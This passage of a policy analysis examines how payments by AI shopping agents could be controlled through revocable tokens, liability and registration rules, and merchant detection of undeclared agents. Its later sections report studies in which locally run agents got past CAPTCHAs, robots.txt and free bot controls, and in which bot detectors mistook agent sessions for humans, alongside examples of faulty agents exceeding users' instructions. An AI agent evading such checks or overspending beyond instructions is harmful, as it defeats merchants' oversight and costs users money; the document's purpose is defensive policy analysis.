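| 3 weeks | 1 week | 75% |

The last row is closest to what the software sellers faced. An agent's operator can switch payment methods much faster, since buying a gift card takes minutes and creating a self-hosted wallet takes seconds, though the wallet still needs money in it. An operator who already has spare instruments loses almost no time. Some spam sponsors also kept spare merchant accounts. Over about six months, McCoy and colleagues' orders from the medicine seller 33Drugs went through four banks. Keeping several accounts open took 33Drugs time and money, but a spare card takes an agent's operator very little of either.

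The authorities can shorten the second interval, and the table suggests that this could matter as much as the choice of credential. But once the agent has switched to an ordinary card, nobody can look it up in a registry, so finding it again will probably take longer than the first time.

The value of a delay also depends on the harm. If an agent is buying up concert tickets to resell and the sale lasts an hour, a two-hour block prevents nearly all of the harm. If the agent is buying advertisements for a long-running scam, its operator can resume the next day, so the delay helps only if somebody uses it to find the operator. Added cost can drive out someone seeking profit, as it did most of the software sellers, but it matters less to someone with another motive.

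Blocking a token also has a disadvantage for investigators, because it alerts the operator. McCoy and colleagues found that some sponsors became far better at spotting test orders once complaints began. An operator who loses a token may switch to a payment method that is harder to trace. If the harm is small and the police are close to identifying the operator, it may be better to leave the token working for another day.

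Delaying payments is a good reason for networks to build fast revocation, but a weaker reason to require designated credentials. Revoking a token delays only the spending that uses it. In the evader's case, a mandate raises that spending from 5% to 10% of the total, so the other 90% is still not delayed.

### Harms that need no payment

All these estimates concern harmful spending, but an agent can do a lot of harm without buying anything. With access to Ana's email, it could send private messages to her colleagues or delete years of correspondence. The agent that invented online profiles in AISI's test doesn't appear to have paid for them. Criminals can also avoid paying for infrastructure, as the spam advertisers did when they sent many of their messages through networks of hijacked computers.

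If only half of the harm from faulty agents depended on payments, stopping 77% of their harmful spending would prevent roughly 38% of the total harm. Preventing the rest would require stopping the agent itself or removing its access to email, files and other accounts.

An agent that pays for its own computing is an exception, because blocking its payments for long enough would shut it down and stop all its harmful activity. Most agents don't pay their own running costs. Ana's agent runs on her provider's servers or her own laptop, and it would keep running after every payment credential it had used stopped working.

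## Laws and liability rules that could require or reward designation

A legislature that required agents to pay only with designated credentials would have to decide who breaks the law when an agent pays another way. It could put the duty on the user, the agent provider, the issuer or network, or the merchant. A lighter option would keep ordinary cards and accounts legal but encourage people to use designated credentials by making those payments safer or cheaper.

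### Which purchases a mandate would cover

Any mandate would need to define what counts as a payment by an agent, which is hard to do. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes of a meeting in June, reports that even the term "agent" has no single agreed definition.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade group for American retail banks, defines its subject narrowly as software that chooses a purchase and pays for it while the consumer takes no active part. The definition excludes automatic bill payments and orders that follow fixed rules. An agent that could buy Ana's $60 kettle from any shop would count, but a standing order for one model from one shop probably would not.

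Muse and ChatGPT Wallet might not count either, because both ask the user to approve each purchase. A provider could then avoid the mandate by adding a confirmation button. But a law covering any software that fills in a checkout form would include ordinary web browsers, which have done that for years. A better test might be whether the software chose the product or the shop and then submitted the payment, even if a person approved the purchase.

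### Who could bear the duty

The table sets out four possible designs. None of them is an existing law.

| Who bears the duty | What they must do | Proof of a breach | Likely penalty | An agent run from open weights at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Give the agent only designated credentials | Evidence that software, not the user, made the purchase | A small fine, or weaker refund rights | Covered, but the evidence is on the user's own computer |
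| Agent provider | Register its agents and stop them from using ordinary instruments | Test purchases and the provider's records | Fines, then a ban on offering agents that pay | Often no provider to hold responsible |
| Issuer or network | Offer and mark the credentials, revoke them on time, and refuse other payments it knows an agent made | Inspections and payment records | Fines or restrictions from its regulator | The payment looks like the customer's own |
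| Merchant | Refuse agents' orders that lack a designated credential | Test orders by an undeclared agent | Fines, or loss of the right to take cards | Covered, if the merchant can recognise the agent |

If the law required users to have their agents pay with designated credentials, someone could always be held responsible for a breach. Munday points out in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that a person always deploys the agent and remains legally responsible for what it does. But a breach would be very hard to prove, because payment records don't show whether the user or the agent entered the card number. Investigators would need records from the agent's provider or access to the user's computer, and no court should let them search someone's home over a small purchase.

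Prosecutors would probably use such a law only after an agent had caused harm. It might help them when they could show that a suspect's agent had paid with an ordinary card but couldn't yet prove fraud. It would deter very few fraudsters, who already risk prison, and it could catch many honest people who had never heard of the rule.

A duty on agent providers would be much easier to enforce, because there are far fewer of them and they control how their agents behave. A regulator could check compliance with test purchases, as the brand owners did with spam sponsors. An investigator would give the agent an ordinary card number, ask it to buy a kettle and see whether it refused. The investigator would also have to test a shop account with a saved card, since that is the easiest way around a block that covers only typed card numbers.

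Britain may already have a legal basis for requiring designated credentials. Participants at the meeting that Clifford Chance describes thought that initiating a payment for someone is a regulated activity, though choosing the product is not. If so, an agent's operator would need a payment licence or a licensed partner, and the regulator could make designation a condition of the licence. However, Ashurst considers the licensing question unsettled. The rules also suit bank transfers better than card payments, so an agent that typed card numbers into a checkout might fall outside them.

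The main gap in a duty on providers is agents that people run at home from open weights. The company that released the model doesn't see the agent's payments, and the developers of the agent software may only have published code that anyone can edit. A law could require both to make their products refuse ordinary cards by default. That would affect people who never change their settings, but a fraudster could remove the restriction or pay someone to do it.

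Issuers and networks are the easiest companies to regulate because they already have supervisors, detailed records and a lot to lose. The law could reasonably require them to offer designated credentials, mark them and revoke them within, say, an hour of a valid request. Requiring them to refuse every other payment by an agent would be a mistake, because they can't recognise most of those payments. If banks were fined for each one they missed, they would refuse anything that looked automated. Even the fairly accurate filter in the earlier example refused about 11 legitimate payments for every harmful one.

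The law could instead require a bank to refuse only payments it knows an agent made. But then a bank could avoid the duty by not checking whether agents made its customers' payments, so regulators would have to specify which signals it must check. Participants at the same meeting also worried that regulators would put most of the burden on financial firms, because they have authority over those firms, while technology companies stayed outside the rules.

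A duty on merchants would cover the most purchases, since every purchase has a seller, and it may not need a statute. According to Clifford Chance, participants expected a certification scheme for agents similar to PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard for companies that handle card data. Card networks enforce that standard through contracts and could likewise make designation a condition of taking cards. The duty would work only if shops could tell an undeclared agent from a person. If the law excused shops that had no way of knowing, an agent that passed for a human customer would escape the rule.

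Requiring providers to use designated credentials and networks to revoke them quickly is probably the most enforceable combination, but it would mainly help with faulty agents from known companies.

### Registration as a condition of trading

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and several co-authors have argued for registration systems that would make AI developers and agents identifiable to governments and courts. In the strongest version, an agent would have to be registered before it could transact at all. Company law works similarly. A company generally gains the power to make contracts and own property by registering, and anyone who wants to sue it can find out where to send the legal papers.

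Registration would reach further than a designation mandate because it wouldn't depend on the payment method. A cloud company would have to check that an agent was registered before renting it a server, whether the agent paid by card or stablecoin. The rule could also cover agents that sell things or open accounts without paying.

The obvious sanction would be for courts to refuse to enforce an unregistered agent's contracts. The law would have to deny enforcement only to the side that broke the rule, as California does with unlicensed builders, who can't sue for their fees. If the seller couldn't enforce the contract either, Ana could use an unregistered agent to order a kettle, keep it and refuse to pay. Even with that limit, the sanction would be weak against a harmful agent that pays in advance for something it receives at once, such as computing time, because its operator would have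 little reason to go to court.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a more detailed kind of identification in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system would have its own identifier, linked to information that others could check before dealing with it. An investigator could use the identifier to find out who was responsible for a malfunctioning system and whom to ask to shut it down. According to the paper, identifiers are most useful where a system could have a large effect on the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people.

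Such an identifier could also let networks revoke more than a single token but less than a whole provider, which they can't do now. If it included the software version, a network could refuse payments from every agent running a faulty version without blocking the provider's other agents.

Chan and colleagues looked mainly at how companies and governments could encourage the use of identifiers, for example by refusing to deal with systems that lacked them. This is a sensible start, but it has the same weakness as a legal duty on merchants, because a shop can ask an agent for its identifier only if it knows it is dealing with an agent.

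Someone running an agent at home could still take part. Clifford Chance describes a proposal in which the user gives her agent a digitally signed credential to present when it pays. The credential links the purchase to her without treating the agent as a legal person, and it works even if the agent exists for only a few minutes. The technology exists but is not yet widely used. Someone would also have to verify the user's name, since a fraudster could sign a credential under a false one.

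### The law in late 2026

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom requires agents to pay with designated credentials. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments. It thought new federal rules were unlikely in the short term because the Trump administration wanted AI to develop freely. It suggested private rules instead, modelled on card network rules but binding AI developers as well as banks and merchants. Visa's rules for registered providers are a partial version of such a system.

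At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on September 2, lawmakers pressed the stablecoin issuer Circle about the identity controls needed when software initiates a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Circle's Heath Tarbert told them that agents need programmable payment systems that operate around the clock. The hearing shows that some lawmakers see the problem, but it did not create a legal duty.

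A bill that Senator Mark Warner was preparing in June could protect people's ability to use an outside agent on a company's website, for example to buy something on Facebook Marketplace, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026). Large platforms have a reason to keep such agents out, because fewer human visitors could reduce their advertising revenue.

This would conflict with a rule that made merchants refuse agents. However, a law could combine the two by requiring large platforms to admit agents that identify themselves and pay with designated credentials, and letting platforms refuse all others. Providers' agents would then gain access to shops that currently block them, which might be a better reason to register than a fine.

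Delaware's proposal resembles registration but is voluntary. The state would create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company, whose day-to-day affairs an AI agent could manage. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that Delaware plans to test the idea in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under close supervision. The legal AI company Norm Ai is leading the work with the office of Delaware's Secretary of State. A bank could open an account for such a company knowing that an agent ran it. But Birch's concern about shell companies would also apply unless the register identified the people behind the company.

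British authorities are further along, though they are mostly trying to make agent payments easier. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, said in March that it would consider whether agent payments needed new or different regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). In July, HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation* asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments should change to support agents. The consultation closed on October 6.

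The UK Treasury has also made a framework for trusting agents a high priority. Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026) reports that the Treasury wants standard ways to identify and verify agents. Industry would lead this work, but the government is open to legislating where necessary. Any British designation mandate could well grow out of these standards.

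In a post that gives personal views rather than Bank of England policy, Munday asks what role a central body should have in mandating agent identity, and compares this with how private firms must check their customers' identities. The comparison is useful because financial firms already make these checks under rules that others set and enforce. Munday also notes that some identity standards for agents work only with particular card networks. A mandate introduced before those standards worked together could tie users to whichever network their agent's provider had joined.

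The EU rules discussed earlier, on customer authentication, access to bank accounts and anonymous cards, don't require payments made by agents to be marked as such. Visa says its live agent purchases in Europe are in line with European requirements, which suggests that EU law allows designated credentials, but not that it requires them. Singapore published guidance on AI agents in January 2026, but it is voluntary. It is less certain whether China or India has a designation rule. Their central banks can impose conditions on payment companies without a new statute, so the slow progress in the US and UK is a poor guide to what they will do.

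### Refund rights in the United States

Without a mandate, the rules on who pays for mistakes give people their main legal reason to choose one credential over another. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit a customer's losses from an unauthorised payment and require the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.

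Suppose Ana's agent orders 40 kettles instead of one, and the extra 39 cost $2,340. If the payment counts as unauthorised, she loses at most $50 on a credit card. On a debit card, the limit is $50 if she reports the payment within two days of discovering it and $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that there is no limit. If the payment counts as authorised, these limits don't apply.

Under Regulation E, if a customer gives someone her card or login details, the payments that person makes generally count as authorised, even if they go against her instructions. This changes once she tells her bank that the person no longer has permission. Goodwin considers this largely settled for both people and AI agents. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* similarly concludes that if an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, the customer probably can't call the payment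 unauthorised, because she gave the agent access to her account.

The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure that the rule covers agents, and Chargeflow notes that regulators haven't yet applied it to them. For an ordinary mistake, Ana should probably assume that Goodwin is right. She has a better argument if a criminal hijacked her agent, because the rule makes an exception when someone obtains a customer's card or login details by fraud. It is unclear, though, whether tricking her agent would count.

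Under Regulation Z, a card purchase counts as authorized if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. Apparent authority means the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable to believe the buyer had permission. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. But Regulation Z also lets customers dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Ana might get her money back for the extra kettles that way, and the shop would usually bear the loss. She is therefore safer giving an agent access to a credit card than to a debit card.

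Neither regulation treats a designated credential differently from an ordinary card number. The main advantage of a token is that it lets Ana end the agent's permission more clearly. If she cancels the token and her bank learns of it, a record shows when she canceled it and which payments came later. If the agent has her ordinary card number, she can tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission, but the bank can't easily separate the agent's later payments from her own.

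Businesses have less protection. Under state law, a business and its bank can agree in advance on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally has to pay even if nobody authorised the order. The risk of such losses gives a company that lets an agent send bank transfers a strong reason to limit what the agent can do, even without a legal reward for designation.

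### Refund rights in Britain

Under British law, whether a customer has to pay depends on whether she consented to the payment in the way she had agreed with her bank. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that customers usually give this consent when they authenticate, for example with a fingerprint. If Ana confirms a $60 payment for a kettle in her banking app, she normally has to pay, even if an agent chose the kettle and added it to the basket.

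A bank must refund a customer for an unauthorised payment unless it can show fraud or gross negligence. It also generally has to refund her if the law required strong authentication and the bank didn't apply any. But a customer who hands over her card and PIN without restrictions may have authorised whatever follows. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service decides these disputes case by case, and it often sides with customers when the pattern of payments suggests fraud.

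A designated credential gives both sides of a dispute better evidence. If Ana asked for one kettle and her agent bought 40, Visa's record of her instruction should show the mistake. If she dislikes the kettle she asked for, the record should show that the agent followed her instruction. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons argues that a court must determine whether an agent exceeded its authority before deciding who bears the loss. Designation makes this easier to determine, which helps users with a genuine complaint but hurts those without one.

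Protection against scams has a bigger gap. Britain has a scheme to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending bank transfers. But Coyle warns that if a fraudster tricks Ana's agent, the payment may still count as authorised even though she made no decision about it, and the scheme's tests assume that a person was deceived. Parliament could extend the scheme to agents that pay through a registered provider, which would give careful users a strong reason to choose designation.

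### Visa's responsibility clause

Visa's rules seem to work in the opposite direction. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to April 18. Rule 4.1.23.10 in the October edition makes the cardholder responsible for any action an agent provider takes, as though she had made the payment herself. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* points out that the same rules require defined instructions and controls, so Visa puts the cardholder's limits on record but still holds her responsible if the provider exceeds them.

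According to Chargeflow, the clause applies to registered providers, so it wouldn't cover Ana if she typed her card number into an agent on her laptop. On paper, she would take on more responsibility if she chose the credential that is easier to control.

The practical difference is probably small. Visa's rules bind banks, not cardholders, so the clause affects Ana only through her bank's terms and its handling of disputes. A network rule can't take away her refund rights under federal law. If she had used an ordinary card, her bank could still argue that she had authorised the agent. Visa's checks should also stop many bad payments.

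Still, Visa hasn't explained how issuers should apply the clause. The card networks have long promised that cardholders won't have to pay for unauthorised purchases, which goes beyond federal law, but it isn't clear how that promise applies when a registered agent makes a mistake. If banks used the clause to reject complaints they would otherwise have accepted, customers who found out would have good reason to avoid registered agents.

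A reasonable argument supports Visa's side. In a July speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked whether the person who deploys an agent should be liable for everything it does. He suggested that, if so, people may need to constrain their agents. A cardholder who knew she would pay for every mistake might prefer to give her agent a token with a $60 limit instead of her whole card. But the rule can influence her choice only if she knows about it, and very few people read the Visa rulebook.

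### American Express's protection

In April 2026 American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which will cover eligible customers for charges caused by an AI agent's error. The protection covers only purchases made by registered agents, according to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*. The customer must have authorised the agent to make the purchase, and the agent must send American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted to buy.

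If this works as announced, Ana would be guaranteed a refund for the 39 extra kettles if a registered agent had bought them, but not if she had typed her card number into an unregistered one. This is the clearest reward for designation that any big card company has offered. It also encourages providers to register, because customers may prefer agents with a refund guarantee.

However, American Express describes the protection as a future one. Its page lists the technical specification for registering agents as still under development and the list of registered agents as coming soon. The announcement also doesn't specify how the protection would affect merchants. American Express issues many of its own cards, so it could pay for refunds itself and treat them as a marketing cost. If it passed the cost on to merchants, some might stop accepting agents' orders.

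Deciding what counts as an error will also be difficult. The extra kettles are an easy case. In a harder case from Goodwin, an agent books a flight that meets all the user's stated conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The agent followed its instructions, but the user might miss the connection. If American Express refused such claims, customers would not be covered for some of the mistakes that worried them most.

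### What merchants and providers gain

Merchants have a reason to prefer designated credentials. If a cardholder says she never authorised a purchase, the issuer usually bears the loss on an authenticated payment made with an agent's token. If the agent entered an ordinary card number, the merchant usually bears the loss, unless the cardholder completed a 3-D Secure check. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* explains that this follows from existing token rules, and that no liability shift specific to agents exists yet.

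The advantage applies only to fraud claims. If Ana admits that her agent placed the order but complains that the colour is wrong, the merchant bears the loss under either method unless it can show that the order matched her instructions. Chargeflow also warns that an agent's label or signature doesn't shift liability by itself. Liability shifts have led merchants to change their systems before, most recently to accept chip cards, but much of the fraud then moved online.

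Disputes can also cost a merchant more than the refund, because card networks penalise shops that attract too many. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, a shop has disputes on 0.6% of its ordinary orders and 6% of its agent orders. If agents placed 20% of the shop's orders, its overall rate would rise to 1.68%. Visa's threshold in several regions is 1.5%, although Visa calculates the rate differently and applies the threshold only to shops with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. A shop in that position might accept only agents with good records of what their users approved, or refuse agents altogether.

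Agent providers have much weaker incentives. Chargeflow finds no card network rule that makes them pay when their agents buy the wrong thing, so their liability comes mostly from contracts and general law. A large retailer may be able to negotiate a contract that makes the provider cover disputed orders, but a small shop usually can't. Customers are in an even worse position. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that legal fees can be high and that most online services use arbitration clauses to prevent customers from suing as a group.

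A new EU law on defective products covers software, including AI systems, but according to Coyle, it excludes purely financial losses. Ana could therefore claim if the kettle injured her, but not for the 39 extra kettles her agent bought. Member states have until this month to implement the law.

| Party | Designated credential | Ordinary card used by an agent | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
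| Visa cardholder | The rules make her responsible for a registered provider's actions | Her bank may argue that she authorised the agent | Slightly away from designation, if she knows the rule |
| American Express cardholder | Refunds for a registered agent's errors, once the protection starts | No equivalent promise | Towards designation |
| Merchant | The issuer usually bears fraud losses | The merchant usually bears fraud losses | Towards designation |
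| Agent provider | No liability for card disputes under network rules | The same | Little effect |

### How far liability could shift behaviour

The protection is worth very little for everyday purchases. If an agent gets one order in 100 wrong and Ana can't return the goods, full protection on a $60 kettle is worth about 60 cents to her. At one error in 1,000, it is worth 6 cents. She might not spend five minutes enrolling a card for that. The protection matters much more for an $800 flight that she can't cancel, especially while agents make mistakes like the one-hour connection.

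Stablecoins could instead draw users away from card protections. The Consumer Bankers Association explains that card networks fund these protections through merchant fees, and that agents looking for lower prices may choose newer payment systems with fewer protections. If a shop offered a 2% discount for paying with a stablecoin, Ana would save $1.20 on the kettle, more than the protection is worth in either case above. An agent told to find the lowest price would probably take the discount.

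FBT Gibbons points out that x402 payments don't offer chargebacks. A user whose agent pays this way might not realise that she has given up that right. Providers could at least ask users before an agent chooses a payment method without refund rights.

A better liability rule would apply to providers, because they decide which payment methods their agents support. A legislature could make a provider repay its users whenever its agent exceeded their instructions, and cap that liability if the agent had paid with a designated credential. A provider with millions of users would notice the difference between capped and uncapped liability, even if each user hardly did. The law could also bar card networks from making customers worse off for choosing a registered agent, which would address the problem in Visa's clause.

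Suppose these changes raised the share of a faulty agent's harmful spending that goes through designated credentials from 50% to 70%. By the earlier estimates for revocation and displacement, revocation would then stop 60% of the harmful spending, up from 43%, compared with 77% under a mandate. These figures are invented, but liability rules could plausibly achieve a good part of what a mandate would, without making it illegal for Ana to use her own card.

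These liability rules would do almost nothing to deter fraudsters. Someone who pays with stolen cards has no use for refund rights, and a provider that intends to disappear doesn't care about future liability. Generous refunds could also attract a new kind of fraud, in which people let an agent buy something they want, keep it, and claim a refund by blaming the agent. American Express's requirement for an authenticated record of the customer's intent should catch many of these claims, but not those from customers who deliberately gave vague instructions.

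## Whether merchants can recognise and refuse undeclared agents

A merchant that wants agents to pay with designated credentials, or is legally required to make them, first has to know when an agent is placing the order. This is fairly easy if the agent identifies itself, because it can sign its requests and the merchant can check the signature. If it doesn't, the merchant has to guess from how the browser connects and behaves. Such guesses can be very accurate in laboratory tests, but a real merchant has to pick out the few agents among customers who are nearly all people.

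### How an agent signs its requests

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their internet address or by the user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or program. Neither method is reliable, because a program can send any user-agent string and an address rented from a cloud company may reveal little about who is using it.

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent sign its requests instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set it out in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. If Ana's agent used it to visit the kettle shop, the steps would be:

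1. The agent's provider creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs its request to the shop with the private key. The signature covers the shop's web address, the address of the public key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
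4. If the signature is valid, the shop admits, slows down or refuses the agent according to its own policy.

A content delivery network, run by a company such as Cloudflare, handles traffic for many websites and can check signatures for all of them, so a shop that uses one doesn't have to check them itself.

A valid signature proves only that somebody with the provider's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major warn that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can publish a key as easily as an honest company can, and can replace a web address that gets a bad reputation. The protocol is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

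An authenticated agent identity doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use one, just as a program can log in with a person's password. This probably matters little for payments, since a shop that blocks the identity's key also stops the script.

Web Bot Auth is also a poor substitute for revoking a payment token. When a card network cancels a token, the agent can no longer use it at any shop, but the Web Bot Auth draft defines no way to revoke a key. A provider can remove a compromised key from its published list, but shops keep accepting the key until their saved copies of the list expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. A shop can block an agent from its site immediately, but the protocol gives it no way to warn other shops.

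### What Visa's protocol adds

Web Bot Auth leaves each shop to decide which agents deserve trust, and it carries no information about the customer. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which the company introduced in October 2025, addresses both problems. Visa lists three elements that an agent can send with its signatures:

- **Agent intent** shows that the agent is a trusted one and that it wants to buy a specific product or learn more about it.
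- **Consumer recognition** shows whether the customer already has an account with the shop or has dealt with it before.
- **Payment information** is optional and carries payment data in a form that suits the shop's checkout.

The shop or its content delivery network checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat. So when Ana's agent arrives, the shop can learn that Visa has approved the agent, that it wants this kettle and that Ana is an existing customer. This gives the shop part of what Birch thinks merchants need, but it still depends on Visa's records for proof that Ana gave the instruction.

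*Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains that Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen work for Cloudflare, which helped both networks with their designs. In Visa's version, the checks include a timestamp and a one-time number, so that nobody can reuse a copied signature. Agents also use separate labels for browsing and paying, so a shop could let an agent compare kettles without letting it buy one.

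A shared standard is much more practical than separate arrangements between merchants and AI providers. Visa's *From bot to buyer* notes that more than 175 million merchant locations accept its cards, and that merchants can't realistically build a custom connection for each AI platform.

### Why a missing signature proves nothing

An order without a signature may have come from Ana herself, since people's browsers don't sign their requests in this way. It may also have come from her agent, if the agent's provider hasn't adopted the standard, or from a fraudster's agent. Arkose's figures suggest that honest undeclared agents are common.

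Meunier and Major are firm that a website that receives an unsigned request has "learned nothing about the sender", and the draft gives it no grounds to treat the request differently. The website can ask for a signature, but Ana's browser can't provide one. A shop that refused everyone without a signature would turn away nearly all its human customers.

If almost every honest agent signed its visits, a shop that noticed software driving an unsigned visit would have better reason to be suspicious. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a possible two-tier web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. To apply those restrictions, a shop would still have to tell anonymous agents from people.

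### Detecting an agent from its browser and behaviour

A website can look for evidence of an agent in the visitor's fingerprint, a collection of technical details such as internet address, encryption settings, browser version and screen size. It can also look at behaviour, including how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested both in *FP-Agent*. They built a website for booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts visits into categories, on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

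An F1 score combines how many visits of each kind a classifier finds with how often its labels are right, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser details alone, 0.999 using behaviour alone and 1 using both.

These high scores fell when the classifier had to judge a task it hadn't seen in training, to between 0.63 and 0.80 for behaviour alone and between 0.93 and 0.97 for the combination. The classifier had to name the right agent, which is harder than telling whether the customer is a person, and a shop mostly needs to know only the latter. But Wang and colleagues didn't design the classifier to recognise agents outside the seven.

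The human sample was also small, at 546 sessions, of which about 109 were in the test set. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could be nearly 3%. A large shop with that error rate would wrongly flag thousands of customers a day.

Most current detectors sort visitors into humans and bots, with no separate category for AI agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a browser. Three misclassified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the sessions as human. The fourth flagged every session, though the researchers think it relied on coincidental signs and would be brittle in practice.

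With a category for agents added, three types of detector caught every agent session in all 30 test runs and never labelled a human session as an agent. But they labelled between 0.7% and 1.5% of human sessions as ordinary bots. A shop that refused bots as well as undeclared agents would lose those customers.

This study's perfect scores rest on narrow evidence. Its human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and its bot data was simulated. The detectors also recognised the automation software Claude was using rather than how an AI model reasons, so an agent that works differently might not produce the same signs.

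Detection also takes time. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to approach its best score. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six agents with 100% accuracy from full visits, but after only three requests to the website their F1 score was just above 0.6. This is less of a problem for payments than for other uses, because a customer usually reaches the checkout at the end of a visit. But if an agent went straight to a product page and bought the item, the shop might have very little activity to analyse.

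### When the agent runs on the user's own computer

A cloud agent connects from its provider's computers, while a local agent uses Ana's home connection and often her usual browser. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in early 2026. The researchers sent six agents and several older automation tools to a set of test websites, visited the same sites themselves and analysed 1,383 visits.

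| Information the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% |
| Encryption settings | 45.4% |
| Internet address and encryption settings | 80.6% |
| Browser details | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

The internet address and encryption settings together identified every cloud agent correctly, and nearly all the errors involved software on the researchers' own machines. Adding browser details fixed most of these errors. But the human visits came from the same two laptops as the local agents' visits. A real shop's customers use thousands of combinations of devices and browsers, so the 99.3% figure is probably too optimistic.

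*Identity Management for Agentic AI* was more pessimistic in 2025, describing the actions of agents in a user's browser as nearly impossible to tell apart from the user's own. Later laboratory results suggest that this overstates the difficulty for agents with their usual settings, but it reasonably describes what a shop can learn from the network connection alone.

The defences that websites already use did much worse than the classifiers. Fayolle and colleagues tested several, including CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles, Cloudflare's free tools and robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which both run locally, got past all of them. Both agents ran on models released in 2025, and today's models are more capable.

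Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots fully blocked only one of the seven agents they tested, Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves. The other six completed the tasks. Paid services may do better, and Cloudflare aims some of these free controls at programs that collect web pages, not at shopping agents. Still, a small shop can't rely on the free tools to keep agents out.

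| Study | What the researchers tested | Best result | Result under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents and 56 students | F1 of 1 | 0.93 to 0.97 on an unfamiliar task |
| Choudhary and colleagues | One agent set-up, 1,025 sessions | Every agent session caught | 30% to 39% passed as human in three of four human-or-bot detectors |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six agents, in the cloud and on local machines | 99.3% accuracy | 80.6% without browser details |
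| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, people and web crawlers | 100% accuracy | F1 just above 0.6 after three requests |

Most of these results describe agents whose developers weren't trying very hard to hide them. Fayolle and colleagues found that settings meant to make some agents less conspicuous often made them easier to detect, but Wang and colleagues expect their detection signals to weaken as agents behave more like people. Fraudsters have the most reason to keep making their agents harder to detect, so detectors will probably do worst against the agents that a mandate most needs to stop.

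### A million checkouts

Like the issuers' filter in the earlier example, a good detector can be wrong about most of the customers it flags if undeclared agents are rare. Suppose a shop has a million checkouts and a detector that catches 90% of undeclared agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. If p is the share of checkouts by undeclared agents and everyone else is a person, then:

share of flags that are right = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))

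| | 5% undeclared agents | 1% undeclared agents | 0.1% undeclared agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared agents | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Agents flagged | 45,000 | 9,000 | 900 |
| People flagged | 9,500 | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 48% | 8% |

The same detector flags roughly 10,000 people in every column, but the number of agents it flags falls from 45,000 to 900. International Business Times put agents' share of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026 at less than 1%, so most shops today are probably between the last two columns. If agents keep spreading without identifying themselves, detection will become more useful even if the technology doesn't improve.

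If undeclared agents make up 0.1% of customers, a detector must wrongly flag no more than about one person in 5,000 for 83% of its flags to be correct. A study with 56 students is too small to measure an error rate that low. A large shop could measure it by running a detector for a few weeks without blocking anyone, then checking a sample of the flagged customers, though it would need a way to tell which of them were people.

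Correctly flagging an undeclared agent also doesn't show that it is harmful. If one in 100 undeclared agents were harmful, the 54,500 customers flagged by the detector in the 5% column would include 450 harmful agents. More than 99% of those flagged would be people or harmless agents.

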